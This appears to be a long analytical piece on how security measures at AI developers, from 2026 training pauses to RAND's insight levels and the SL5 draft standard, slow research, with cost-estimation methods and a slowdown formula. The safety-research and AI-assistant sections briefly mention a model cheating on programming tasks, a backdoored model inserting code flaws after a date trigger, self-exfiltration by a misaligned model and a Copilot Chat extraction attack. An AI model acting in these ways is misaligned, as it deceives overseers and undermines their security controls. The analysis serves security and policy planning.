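OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the restrictions of 7 August. The company acknowledged delaying parts of the model's development and release but did not publish the original release date. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI had told the government it planned to delay the release. If the model was due on 20 July or later, the security work delayed it by at most 45 days.

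Astra could not show the effect of holding back the largest RL run, because that run was for later versions. GPT-6.1 Astra might have shown it, but OpenAI shelved that model because of its behaviour. If a successor to Astra is late, the cause could be either the held-back run or the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, three weeks after reporting that most of its RL had resumed, and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. So the summer's pauses did not stop the company from producing new models, though they may have delayed them by a few weeks. At the end of November, Anthropic also disclosed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company was waiting for better protection against misuse, so this pause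 is not a cost of securing its own systems.

Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's pretraining delay because, as techtrenches.dev points out, nobody outside the company saw the original November date. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would spend the delay on their later training, as it would have done anyway. Anthropic had already described the delay in its prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences, so it probably did move a training run, but it may have lost less than six weeks of progress.

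### Capability trends

The pauses are hard to see in the evidence on how fast AI is improving. In August 2026, experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. More computing power and better coding agents probably contributed. The measure also excludes anyone who ran no experiments, so a researcher whose work stopped completely would not lower it.

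In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, when both companies had stopped some of their training. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. A developer that worked twice as fast as before but lost 25 days in a year would still make about 1.9 years of progress at its old pace. Its output would appear to have risen sharply, even though each lost day meant losing twice as much research as before.

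Such short delays are unlikely to show up in a published index like that of the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model. If the best score on such an index rose by 15 points a year, a two-week delay would equal about 0.6 points and a six-week delay about 1.7. The best score rises only when somebody releases a better model, so it goes up in uneven steps at irregular intervals, and a two-week delay to one of them would not stand out.

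Some metrics would not show the effect of the summer pauses at all. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed tracking how well models predict text, which mainly reflects pretraining. Exame notes that later training can make a model more capable without changing this result. A pause in RL could therefore hold back a model's capability considerably without changing the metric.

Pachocki attributed OpenAI's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation. If he is right, much of what the company released that summer came from earlier work, and missing experiments in August would affect later models.

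The lag will probably be longest for Anthropic's pretraining delay. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay does not affect the models customers can already use. The new model will still need RL and safety tests after pretraining, and either could take more or less time than planned. Smaller experiments are continuing during the delay, and Amodei expects them to make up for some, but not most, of the six weeks.

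## What protection against the most capable states would demand of researchers

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic lasted days or weeks, but a developer that wanted to keep its techniques from the most capable states would have to restrict its researchers every working day. Under the strictest rules, they could not work from home, bring a phone into the office or ask someone on another team how a method works.

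RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights and the first draft of the SL5 standard describe such rules in detail, but their passages on costs give no figure for how much research a developer would lose. Security experts in the RAND study generally accepted that the cost would be high but disagreed about whether it was worth it.

### From ISL2 to ISL5

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues designed each insight security level to stop the same attackers as the weight level with the same number. ISL1 is mostly ordinary computer security. The table lists some of the rules a researcher would notice at the higher levels. Each level also includes the rules of the levels below it.

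| Level | What changes for a researcher |
|---|---|
| ISL2 | Sees other teams' sensitive work only if a task requires it; lets the company manage any phone used for work; sends nothing sensitive by text message or personal email |
| ISL3 | Uses no personal devices or USB drives for sensitive work; has limits on screenshots, printing and copying text; signs a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment |
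| ISL4 | Runs the most sensitive work on air-gapped networks; has no outside AI coding assistant; works remotely only from approved fixed locations; needs approval for trips abroad; goes through a search when leaving secure areas |
| ISL5 | Does no remote work on insights; belongs to only one of the top compartments; discusses insights only in approved rooms; faces tighter travel limits and may have to live on site |

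Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL2 to impose little burden. They expect staff to notice the constraints of ISL3, which are similar to those defence contractors already accept. ISL4 and ISL5 would probably change how the whole organisation works.

Some ISL4 rules affect employees' private lives. Staff with access to the most sensitive insights must report any relationship that could expose them to pressure. Those with the most privileged access must take holidays, so that a stand-in has a chance to notice misconduct. Researchers who object to these rules can move to a competitor that doesn't have them.

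Other ISL4 rules could interfere with experiments. A developer might circulate slightly different versions of a training recipe so that it can trace a leaked copy to the group it came from. A researcher who unknowingly built on an altered version might get results that colleagues could not reproduce. Working copies of sensitive data also expire, so anyone who wants to recheck an old result may have to request the data again.

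At ISL5, only people cleared by a single country may see the most sensitive insights, and the developer does not routinely share them with foreign staff. A company with many foreign researchers would have to move them to other work or lose them. The idea of living on site recalls wartime Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer let the scientists there discuss everything with one another, while ISL5 would restrict what teams could share with each other as well as with outsiders.

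### One question at every level

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues show how compartments work by following one request through an imaginary company. A team there has found a training recipe that needs much less computing power than competitors' methods. Dr Chen, who works on another team and chooses training data, wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

Without compartments, a colleague answers Chen's question by pasting the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL2, Chen asks her manager, who asks the head of the other team, who sends a summary. Chen gets her answer without seeing the recipe. The arrangement depends only on managers' judgement.

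At ISL3, the other team's work has a codeword and a formal list of people with access. Someone on that list writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it through a channel that records every transfer. The monitoring system raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything.

At ISL4, two people must approve the request. The summary contains a hidden mark that identifies it as Chen's copy, and the limits on where she can send it also apply to any document she writes from it.

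At ISL5, Chen does not know who works in the other compartment. She sends her question to administrators who are not cleared to see technical content. Two researchers in that compartment write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it on a storage device to a handover point under the two-person rule.

Her question has taken up the time of at least four other people, and if the answer prompts another question, they all have to repeat the process. The administrators cannot tell her that she has asked the wrong thing. The Chicago physicists had the same trouble during the Manhattan Project, when engineers' questions reached them without context. A short conversation between Chen and the recipe's inventors might have settled the matter, or led to a better recipe that neither would have thought of alone.

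The company gets protection in return. An attacker who takes over every computer on Chen's team at ISL5 learns nothing about the recipe beyond her summary. The attacker has to start a separate operation against the other compartment to steal the rest.

### The experts' judgement

RAND held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended and ten others contributed separately. The participants rated how feasible each kind of attack was and how well various security measures would work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each, and later asked for comments on a draft of the levels.

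Most of the twenty participants were security specialists. Eight worked in security engineering or security leadership, three knew how spies recruit and deceive people, and three specialised in hardware security. RAND lists one participant under AI research and one under AI safety. The people who would have to work under these rules therefore had little part in judging them.

The study was also about attacks and defences, so it was not designed to measure lost research. When RAND's researchers sorted the experts' comments by subject, they had a category for the effort of introducing a measure but none for the research time lost afterwards. They give no percentage for lost research in their discussion of trade-offs or in the appendices on methods, the measures at each level and the use of compartments.

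Experts disagreed strongly about measures that would harm productivity, collaboration or working culture. They generally did not dispute the need for strong security or its high cost, but disagreed mainly about whether the protection was worth the cost to a particular organisation. Some experts with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and radio shielding were necessary or good value, while most of those from intelligence considered them essential.

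This is fairly good evidence that protection against the most capable states would substantially hinder research, because people who favour strict security have little reason to exaggerate its drawbacks. It does not show whether research would take a tenth longer or three times as long.

In RAND's earlier study of model weights, the experts disagreed about whether some measures would disrupt work much. Protecting insights is likely to be more disruptive, because it requires restricting what people say, write and show each other, whereas a developer can lock weights in a few servers without restricting most conversations.

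### Working inside an SL5 building

Version 0.1 of the SL5 standard (Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026) covers only the requirements that developers must start preparing for years ahead, such as buildings, hardware and vetting programmes. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force says it thinks developers on their present course will probably reach automated AI research before they reach SL5. A developer in that position would have to continue with weaker protection or wait for construction to finish.

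The draft divides buildings into Black Zones and Red Zones, which are built to an adapted version of the government's rules for SCIFs. Any computer with a network connection to protected information must be in a Red Zone, so the researchers' offices have to be Red Zones and nobody can log in from home.

Researchers may not have wireless devices, cameras, microphones or video-conferencing equipment in a Red Zone. Two colleagues at different sites could exchange messages over the isolated network but could not hold a video call from their desks.

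The draft sorts staff into five clearance levels, and only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Someone at that level must accompany everyone else the whole time. If a visiting engineer spends a day repairing a machine, a cleared colleague loses most of that day to escorting them. Under the two-person rule, a researcher who wants to finish an experiment in the evening needs someone else to stay too.

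Locking up also takes researchers' time. Guards must be able to respond to an alarm within five minutes if staff leave secret material out in a room when they go home, but have 15 minutes if staff lock it in approved containers. A developer can pay for more guards nearby or have its researchers lock everything away each night.

A developer that wants to protect only its weights and encryption keys could adopt fewer of the building rules than one that also wants to protect its insights or prevent sabotage. Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate the cost of either set of rules. The shielded rooms may be a modest part of that cost, as the earlier example of an office for 500 researchers suggested.

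### Where the time would go

Approvals would be one source of delay. Suppose a reviewer can handle an average of ten requests a day, and requests arrive at random. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the average time in days from request to decision is one divided by the reviewer's spare capacity in requests per day. If an average of five requests arrive each day, the spare capacity is five and the average decision takes a fifth of a day. If nine arrive, it takes one day, and if nine and a half arrive, it takes two.

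If a developer keeps its reviewers almost fully occupied, its researchers will have to wait for approval. It could hire more reviewers, but at least one of the two people who approve an operation on the weights must have the highest clearance, and such people will be scarce.

Researchers who work directly with the weights of the most capable models would also have to wait for any code to be tested and signed before it ran in the enclaves. They could save time by submitting twenty variations of an experiment at once. But in exploratory work, the choice of each variation often depends on the result of the one before, so many of the twenty would be wasted.

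New data would also arrive slowly. Everything from outside must wait in a separate area while software checks it for material planted to corrupt a model and people review what the software flags. If a researcher wants to import a million documents and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand, reviewers must read 1,000 harmless documents, which takes 83 hours at five minutes each. The developer may review only a sample, but would then have to do without many of the other flagged documents. Thiergart and colleagues concede that even the best available checks would not stop a sophisticated attacker, so it is uncertain how much protection this delay would provide.

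Some experiments might become impossible, especially training runs spread over several sites. The draft allows encrypted links between sites for ordinary work on the isolated network, but it bars direct connections between enclaves at different sites. Staff must carry encrypted disks between sites for any transfer above the data limit.

Disks can hold plenty of data, but moving them between sites is slow. When several sites train one model together, they normally combine their adjustments to the weights after every step. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that sites could exchange their adjustments once a day by disk during reinforcement learning. If a step takes ten seconds, each site's copy of the model would change 8,640 times between exchanges, and the copies might become too different to combine well.

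Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a long-distance link can ever be safe from the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row. If so, they may relax their restriction on such links. Otherwise, a developer that needs more processors than one site can power will have to change its training methods or build a larger site. They have asked for evidence on the links and for new ways of training under the restriction.

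### Safety research

Safety research might suffer more than other research because it often needs access to the newest models. A researcher studying whether models deceive their users needs a model capable of doing so, while one looking for a more efficient training method can often test the idea on a small model first, outside the enclave.

The effect would be strongest in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works inside. This work needs direct access to the weights, so the SL5 draft puts it in the enclaves when the model is among the most capable. Researchers typically look at one part of the model, form a guess and immediately test it on another part. The ban on interactive coding would interrupt this process.

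Compartments could cause similar trouble. Suppose a model has learned to cheat on programming tasks. To find out why, a safety researcher may need to see the training data, the tasks and the code that scores the answers. If the developer keeps these in three of its top compartments, nobody at ISL5 is allowed to work in all three. Researchers would have to work from summaries written by people who don't know which details matter.

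Research would be even harder for outsiders, who could not connect remotely to an air-gapped network. They would have to come to the building, and anyone without the highest clearance would need an escort. Outside evaluators found weaknesses in OpenAI's controls in 2026. Under SL5 rules, a review like that would take more of the developer's staff time, and a university researcher might never be allowed in.

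But the enclaves would slow work on capabilities too, because training and fine-tuning the most capable models also happen there. Much safety research needs only a model's answers, and the draft allows researchers outside an enclave to send questions to a model inside it. Researchers could also study less dangerous models on the wider network without these restrictions. Safety research as a whole would therefore slow more than capabilities work only if a larger share of it needed the weights or knowledge from several compartments, and nobody has published that share for any developer.

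Strong security also serves some aims of safety research, because measures that keep spies out would make it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself elsewhere. The first draft, however, contains no measures designed specifically for that danger. A developer that wanted both strong security and safety research could give safety teams priority in the approval queues, build interpretability tools and have them reviewed in advance, and let a few investigators cross compartments under close supervision. Letting investigators cross compartments would be an exception to ISL5 and would make them attractive recruits for a spy agency.

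### AI assistants behind an air gap

An air gap used to deprive programmers mainly of web searches and easy downloads. AI now writes much of the code at the leading developers, so an air gap that cut researchers off from their AI assistants would deprive them of far more.

Suppose a project takes eight days when people write the code and two when AI writes it, and security approvals add two days either way.

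| | Work | Approvals | Total with security | Total without security | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write all the code | 8 days | 2 days | 10 days | 8 days | 1.25 |
| AI writes the code, but only outside the gap | 8 days | 2 days | 10 days | 2 days | 5 |
| AI writes the code on both sides of the gap | 2 days | 2 days | 4 days | 2 days | 2 |

In this example, losing the assistant raises the slowdown factor from 1.25 to five. Running an assistant inside the air gap lowers it to two, which is still higher than before AI because the approvals still take two days, now half of a much shorter project.

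ISL4 would permit coding assistants that run on a developer's own computers, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rule out only those that communicate with an outside company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can run their own models this way. A smaller developer without a good coding model would have to use one with public weights. Staff at any of these companies would also lose access to competitors' models that were better than their own.

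An assistant inside the air gap would still be less useful than one outside, because it could not look up the latest documentation or download new software libraries. The developer would have to import copies of both, keep them up to date, and put each copy through the same checks as other outside data.

The cap on data leaving an enclave might also matter. Thiergart and colleagues have not set a figure, but one of RAND's designs caps its whole isolated network at 50 gigabytes a month. If an enclave had the same cap, and each AI agent wrote 50 tokens (fragments of words) a second at four bytes a token, the complete output of about 96 agents working around the clock could leave. If nine-tenths of that output were reasoning that could stay inside, the cap would be enough for about 960 agents.

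Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the reasoning in this way. They also suggest that the strongest model could write only the plan for an experiment, and weaker models outside the enclave could carry it out. This saves data, but researchers lose some of the benefit of the best model if the weaker ones make more mistakes.

Compartments also limit an assistant's usefulness. A coding assistant works best when it can read the company's whole codebase, but it may then suggest one team's secret method to a programmer on another team. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also describe a 2025 demonstration in which attackers could use GitHub's Copilot Chat to extract source code and access keys from private projects. A developer could give each compartment its own assistant with access only to that compartment's files, but that assistant could not point out that another team had already solved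 a problem.

The draft does allow models to write and run experiments outside the enclaves, in closed-off environments, using code that has not had full human review. This would remove many of the two-day waits in the example, but work that needs the weights would still have to wait for testing and a signature.

AI could shorten those waits too, as it did when Anthropic used Claude to help review routine code. But an AI reviewer might share the faults of the model that wrote the code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment with a model trained to insert security flaws into its code when the year changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. If a developer treats its models as possible insider threats, as the SL5 draft recommends, having one copy approve another's work provides little of the protection of a two-person rule.

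A developer's own models would therefore recover much of the research output lost to an air gap, but not the time spent waiting for people. These waits would matter more as the models became faster. SL5 is meant mainly for developers close to fully automated AI research, where human approvals could limit the speed of much of the work.

### Whether the price is worth paying

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research regards protection against the most capable states as prohibitively burdensome and has written of a "crippling tax". A developer slowed by such measures may lose its lead to a less careful competitor, which would make the secrets it protected less valuable. Researchers may also leave for that competitor and take what they know with them.

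Others consider the lost research small compared with the danger. The SL5 Task Force argues that a safe future depends on strong security for the most advanced AI, and that hostile states must not be able to take control of it. People who expect AI to transform military power within a few years are likely to accept losing a lot of research to keep it from being stolen.

The two sides could agree on the size of the slowdown and still disagree about what to do, as a rough calculation shows. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Two years at that rate is three halvings, so a competitor that stole two years of insights could do the same work with an eighth of the computing power.

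If security slows research by a factor of 1.5, each halving takes 12 months, and the developer achieves two in two years instead of three. It gives up one halving to avoid handing three to a competitor. If the developer cares equally about its own loss and its competitor's gain, the security is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of the theft by more than about 33 percentage points. The required reduction is about 9 percentage points for a slowdown factor of 1.1 and 50 for a factor of two.

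These figures favour security in that they are based on a thief who gets everything and can use it at once, which would take engineers and processors that many thieves lack. They count against security in that they leave out the possibility that someone might use the stolen techniques to build weapons, and they apply the slowdown to all progress, although the developer would still learn from published research at the usual speed. The slowdown factor and the chance of theft are both guesses, so people who start from different guesses can reach opposite conclusions without either side making a mistake.

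A developer can't be sure these measures will work, since even SL5 requires only that a system could plausibly be claimed to stop the most capable states. A small reduction in the chance of theft might not justify requiring researchers to live on site and give up remote work.

Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, has argued for protecting weights first. One reason is that weights are kept in fewer places, so protecting them strongly disrupts fewer people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a developer might reasonably aim for the fourth level for its weights and only ISL2 for its insights. On their scale, a developer meets an insight level only if its weights are also suitably protected, partly because someone with the weights can work out some of the techniques behind them.

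Protecting model weights first leaves research insights more exposed, and a state with plenty of processors and engineers may want those insights more, because a stolen model soon goes out of date. Putting weights first makes most sense if the likely thief wants to use a model immediately, or if the developer's best ideas will soon become public.

Developers could also try to make these measures less disruptive to research. Anthropic's small prototype of a secure environment is an early attempt to find out which kinds of work are disrupted most. The SL5 Task Force plans to build prototypes of security measures for whole computing clusters. Such trials are most useful before a developer commits to a building, because if researchers find that one rule causes most of the delay, engineers can still look for another way to stop the same attack.

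Government help could make some measures cheaper or more effective. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, who also worked on both of RAND's studies, proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff vetting and facilities. The programme would give American companies the option of reaching SL5 if the government came to consider it strategically important. Thiergart and colleagues mention better encryption devices that only the government and its contractors can obtain, and background checks that a private company has no legal power to carry out.

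This help would require government clearances, which can take more than six months to get and are normally open only to American citizens. A developer that relied on them might be better protected against spies but have fewer researchers who could enter the building.

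## How slowdown estimates are made and repeated

A developer that has not measured how much research it loses to security can ask experts, look at similar projects, use a cost model or add up the extra time each task would take. For ordinary software, estimates of how much labour the strictest security adds range from about 75 per cent to more than 3,000 per cent. For AI developers, the best-known public estimates mostly concern how long the protection would take to build rather than how much research would be lost.

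### Polling experts

*Secure Software Development Levels and Costs* (Boehm and Venson, 2020) reports a poll of security specialists on how much labour secure programming adds. The poll used the Delphi method, in which a facilitator collects everyone's estimates, sends round a summary and asks again. Seventeen people answered in the first round and 14 in the second. They averaged about 11 years' experience in secure development and about the same in estimating software projects.

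The specialists compared the most rigorous security practices with the least rigorous.

| Type of work | Average increase in effort | Median increase in effort |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and design | 1.96 times | 1.5 times |
| Coding and tools | 2.05 times | 1.4 times |
| Checking and testing | 2.56 times | 1.75 times |
| All three multiplied together | 10.3 times | 3.7 times |

The average is much higher than the median because a few people gave very high answers. Multiplying the rows widens the gap, so the same poll gives an increase of nearly four times using medians or more than ten times using averages.

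Multiplying the answers is correct only if each one describes the effect on the whole project. If each describes only its own part of the work, so that 1.75 for testing means that testing alone takes 1.75 times as long, the whole project would take between 1.4 and 1.75 times as long by the median figures, less than half the 3.7 that multiplying gives. A small ambiguity in a question can therefore change the estimate more than the experts' disagreement does.

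The specialists also expected security features to enlarge the program, by a median factor of 1.675 at the top level. If effort grows in proportion to size, the combined increase in effort is a factor of 6.2 using the medians and nearly 20 using the averages.

Experts in such polls seldom find out whether their earlier estimates were right, so experience may not have made them accurate. Answers get closer together in a second round, but this may be because people move towards the majority rather than because their estimates improve. Boehm and Venson recruited their participants from a software security group on LinkedIn, and people who work in security may judge its burden differently from the programmers who must follow the rules. RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights also relied mostly on security specialists.

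Interviews can show that cost matters without showing how large it is. *Challenges in Developing Secure Software* (2025) reports that seven interviewees from the German software industry mentioned high costs, more than mentioned any other problem, but a slowdown factor can't be calculated from a count like that.

### Comparing with past projects

An estimator can instead start from similar finished work, but the answer then depends heavily on which work seems similar. Comparing an AI developer with anthrax research gives a cost increase of nearly four times, while the seL4 team's forecast for a second verified kernel suggests a factor of two.

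The estimator also has to adjust for size. *Advancing the Art of Cybersecurity Cost Estimating* (MacDougall, Gellatly and Kleinman, 2024) describes an imaginary organisation building a shipment-tracking system. The organisation has cost records from an earlier secure system with half as much software and a quarter as many users. If security for the old system cost $1 million, scaling by software gives $2 million for the new one and scaling by users gives $4 million. The right choice depends on whether most of the money goes on writing code or on managing accounts, which may not be clear from the old records.

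Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects, developed reference-class forecasting to correct for planners' optimism. The forecaster works out how far each finished project of the same kind exceeded its original estimate, then raises the new estimate by enough to cover most of those overruns. For example, if 80 per cent of comparable projects overran their schedules by no more than half, a 12-month plan would become an 18-month plan with a one-in-five chance of taking longer.

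*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared forecast and actual costs for 258 transport projects. On average, costs exceeded forecasts by 45 per cent for rail, 34 per cent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 per cent for roads. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) found an average overrun of 27 per cent in 1,471 computing projects, but about one in six overran by an average of 200 per cent. The rest therefore came in slightly under budget as a group. A developer that added 27 per cent to its budget would usually have money left over but would occasionally fall far short.

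The method suits construction and large retrofits, which have a planned cost and finishing date. Microsoft's 2002 security push and the new security systems at Los Alamos and in Nevada all took longer or cost more than planned, but these three do not make a reference class. Auditors and journalists write about projects that go wrong, so published cases will exaggerate the usual overrun. A forecaster would need the records of all such projects, including those that went smoothly.

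Reference-class forecasting is much less useful for estimating the daily loss of research. It corrects estimates by comparing earlier estimates with what happened, and AI developers have not published estimates alongside the actual results.

### Cost models

A parametric cost model is a formula fitted to past projects. The best known for software is COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which Barry Boehm first published with data from 63 projects, according to *Negative Results for Software Effort Estimation* (2016). Its successor, COCOMO II, has this form:

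Effort = A × Size^E × M₁ × M₂ × … × M₁₇

Effort is in person-months of 152 hours, and size is in thousands of lines of code. A is a constant, 2.94 in the standard version. The exponent E depends on five features of the project, such as how well the team works together. Each M is a multiplier for something that makes the work easier or harder, such as the skill of the programmers. A multiplier is 1 in the ordinary case, and a value of 1.2 adds 20 per cent to the effort.

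The usual way to include security in an effort estimate is to add an eighteenth multiplier. *Costing the Development of Secure Systems* (Boehm, Colbert and colleagues, 2004) gives an example with made-up values. A program has a million lines of ordinary code and 10,000 lines of trusted code, the part that enforces the security rules. With every other multiplier and the exponent set to 1, doubling the effort on the trusted code adds only 1 per cent to the effort for the whole project. Multiplying it by seven, the highest value in the example, adds 6 per cent. If all the code had to meet the highest standard, the whole project would take seven times the effort.

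Researchers have proposed very different values for the multiplier. *Costs of Secure Software Development* (Boehm and Venson, 2020) compared four models, and the table gives the highest rating in each.

| Model | Multiplier at the highest security rating | Basis | Validation by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCOMO II extension, 2003 | 1.75 | Expert estimates | None |
| COSECMO, 2008 | 8.8 to 32 | Expert estimates and two inputs from one company | None |
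| Weapon systems model, 2014 | 1.87 | Expert estimates and 73 data points | Statistical cross-validation |
| Secure operating system model, 2015 | 3 to 3.75 | Expert estimates | One case study |

Some of the spread comes from differences in the models' highest ratings. COSECMO's scale goes up to EAL7, the top assurance level in the Common Criteria, while a rating of "high" in the weapons model might cover much less.

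The largest figure in the comparison is COSECMO's upper estimate of 3,125 per cent added cost for EAL7. The upper estimate is 80 per cent for EAL3, 200 per cent for EAL4, 500 per cent for EAL5 and 1,250 per cent for EAL6. Each estimate, including the one for EAL7, is exactly 2.5 times the one before, which suggests that the EAL7 figure is not a precise measurement. If the cost only doubled at each level, the EAL7 estimate would be 1,280 per cent. Even the factor of five to six for seL4, which had a full proof of its code, is below the bottom of COSECMO's range for EAL7.

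Older estimates disagree as well. Boehm and colleagues mention a 1988 estimate that very secure software costs eight times as much, a 1990s model that put the factor at 3.43, and a 2002 report of a secure system that cost less overall than usual. Careful work can save money later by preventing faults, so the added cost of security will be higher in a study that covers only development than in one that includes later repairs.

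MacDougall and colleagues repeat a more recent range, an increase of 19 to 102 per cent, from a paper that Venson, Clark and Boehm published in January 2024. That is a multiplier of 1.19 to 2.02, well below the 3.7 implied by the median answers in the 2020 poll. In 2020 Boehm and Venson planned to combine the experts' answers with data from finished projects, and the project data probably lowered the result. MacDougall and colleagues warn that the range still needs to be validated and covers only part of the cost of a secure system. Estimators must add other costs, such as software licences, testing and systems engineering.

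The 19 to 102 per cent range also does not measure how much security measures slow research at an AI developer. It describes the extra labour of writing secure software, whereas a researcher behind an air gap may write ordinary software and lose time because the data has to arrive on a disk.

Cost models can also count the same work twice. Boehm and colleagues point out that security overlaps with existing multipliers for reliability and documentation. The size of the program is uncertain too, and at the start of a project its builders may not know it to within a factor of four. An error of that size would be much larger than the difference between 19 and 102 per cent.

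### Adding up task times

In task-time accounting, an estimator lists the tasks that security affects, counts how often people do each one, and multiplies by the extra minutes or days it takes. One such estimate is the five minutes a day at phone lockers in the example of an office for 500 researchers.

MacDougall and colleagues list seven categories of security work during a software project's development and three afterwards. They explain that organisations often record security spending under hosting, software licences or the help desk, so the total isn't recorded anywhere. They had no finished projects to test their list on, and their two worked examples are imaginary.

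Estimates of the time spent on security training depend on which tasks are counted. Boehm and colleagues give a rule that each hour of teaching takes 10 to 20 hours to prepare, so a four-hour course would take 40 to 80 hours. If 500 researchers attended, they would spend 2,000 hours in class. An estimate that counted only the training department's preparation time would miss at least 96 per cent of the total.

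The method overstates the loss if a researcher does other useful work while waiting for an approval. The government's method overstated the loss from the Los Alamos stand-down in this way. The method also overstates the loss if two delays overlap, because a simple sum counts the shared time twice. It understates the loss if the list leaves out a task.

Adding up task times is still probably the best way to start estimating the slowdown from daily security rules at an AI developer. A company can check each part of the sum against its own records, which it cannot do with an expert's overall impression or a multiplier from weapons software. For example, it can replace a guess about waiting times with a figure from a month of logs.

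### A formula for the slowdown

Task times lead to a simple formula for the slowdown factor. Take a body of research that would need one year without security measures. Let f be the share of that year spent on work that the new controls would affect, and let k be the number of times as long that work takes under the controls. The affected work then takes f × k years, and the rest still takes 1 − f years. The slowdown factor S is the sum:

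S = 1 − f + fk

Suppose, for illustration, that f is 0.4 and k is 1.5. Neither value comes from a developer. The unaffected work takes 0.6 years and the affected work takes 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 years, so S is 1.2. Each researcher completes 1 ÷ 1.2, or 83 per cent, of the work they would otherwise have completed, a fall of 17 per cent.

Research output may fall by less than labour does, because it also depends on computing power. Economists often assume that output is proportional to labour raised to one power multiplied by computing raised to another. If labour and computing matter equally, both exponents are 0.5, and output is proportional to the square root of labour times computing. With the same computing power and 83 per cent of the labour, output is √0.83, or about 91 per cent, of its previous level, a fall of about 9 per cent.

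Suppose the developer also stops all research for three weeks in the year to repair its security. It then works for 49 weeks out of 52, or 94 per cent of the year, and 0.94 × 0.91 is 0.86, so the total loss is 14 per cent. If the processors keep doing equally useful work while the researchers are idle, the loss is about 11 per cent.

The table keeps f at 0.4 and varies k.

| Time multiple, k | Slowdown factor, S | Fall in output per researcher | Fall in research output | Fall with a three-week stop |
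|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.04 | 4% | 2% | 8% |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 17% | 9% | 14% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 29% | 15% | 20% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 44% | 25% | 30% |
| 5 | 2.6 | 62% | 38% | 42% |

A developer that knows the length of its pauses but has only guessed k does not know whether to work first on the pauses or the daily controls. The three-week stop does more harm than a year of daily controls if k is 1.1, but less than half as much if k is 2.

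The formula can also be written as S − 1 = f × (k − 1), so halving the share of work under controls reduces the slowdown by the same amount as halving the extra time they add. But f cannot exceed 1, while k has no upper limit. If k is 1.5, the slowdown factor is at most 1.5, even if the controls cover all the work. If k is 10 because a one-hour test takes a day to approve, controls on only a tenth of the work give a slowdown factor of 1.9.

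The value of f in the formula must be the share of time that the affected work took before the controls, and it is easy to use the share afterwards by mistake. In the example, researchers spend 0.6 of every 1.2 years on the affected work after the controls are introduced, or half their time. An estimator who surveyed them then and used 0.5 would get a slowdown factor of 1.25 instead of 1.2.

The exponents are uncertain too. If labour had an exponent of 0.3 and computing 0.7, research output would fall by 5 per cent rather than 9, and with the exponents reversed it would fall by 12 per cent. Some security measures, such as OpenAI's new monitoring, also use computing power. If every experiment needed 1.2 times the computing as well as 1.2 times the labour, output would fall by the full 17 per cent.

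None of these figures counts the ideas that researchers drop because of the controls.

### From "starting today" to "three years"

Several documents that build on RAND's 2024 study of model weights discuss the time or effort needed to reach SL5. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) described the study's findings shortly before RAND published them. IFP, an American think tank, published Nevo's proposal for a national programme.

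| Date | Source | What it says about time or effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | RAND | If AI improves rapidly within a few years, sufficient security will need investments "starting today" |
| May 2024 | *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* | Developers must "immediately" begin, and SL5 "will almost certainly require" extensive work with national security agencies |
| May 2025 | *Security*, a talk by Lisa Thiergart | The SL5 Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 "within the coming three years" |
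| Undated | IFP | Government needs to coordinate its work "over the next 2–3 years" |
| 2026 | Thiergart and colleagues | Some measures "must be planned years in advance" |

RAND's statement is conditional on AI improving quickly, and it concerns the investments needed for sufficient security in general. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* instead ties the urgency to developers hoping to train and store highly capable models safely. It also reduces SL5 to four examples: secure rooms, isolated networks, hardware checks and regular test attacks. A reader who knew SL5 only from this description would underestimate what it requires.

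The published RAND study concluded that a developer would probably need government help, which is a weaker claim than the "almost certainly" in the earlier description. That description may have been based on a draft, so it was not necessarily an exaggeration.

Thiergart's talk gave three years as a target for making SL5 possible for developers, which meant about May 2028. The task force hoped to get there sooner, and it did not predict that any developer would adopt SL5. Someone who repeated "within three years" in 2027 without giving the date of the talk would imply a target of 2030. IFP's figure of two to three years covers the government's work on the programme, which could finish late or fail.

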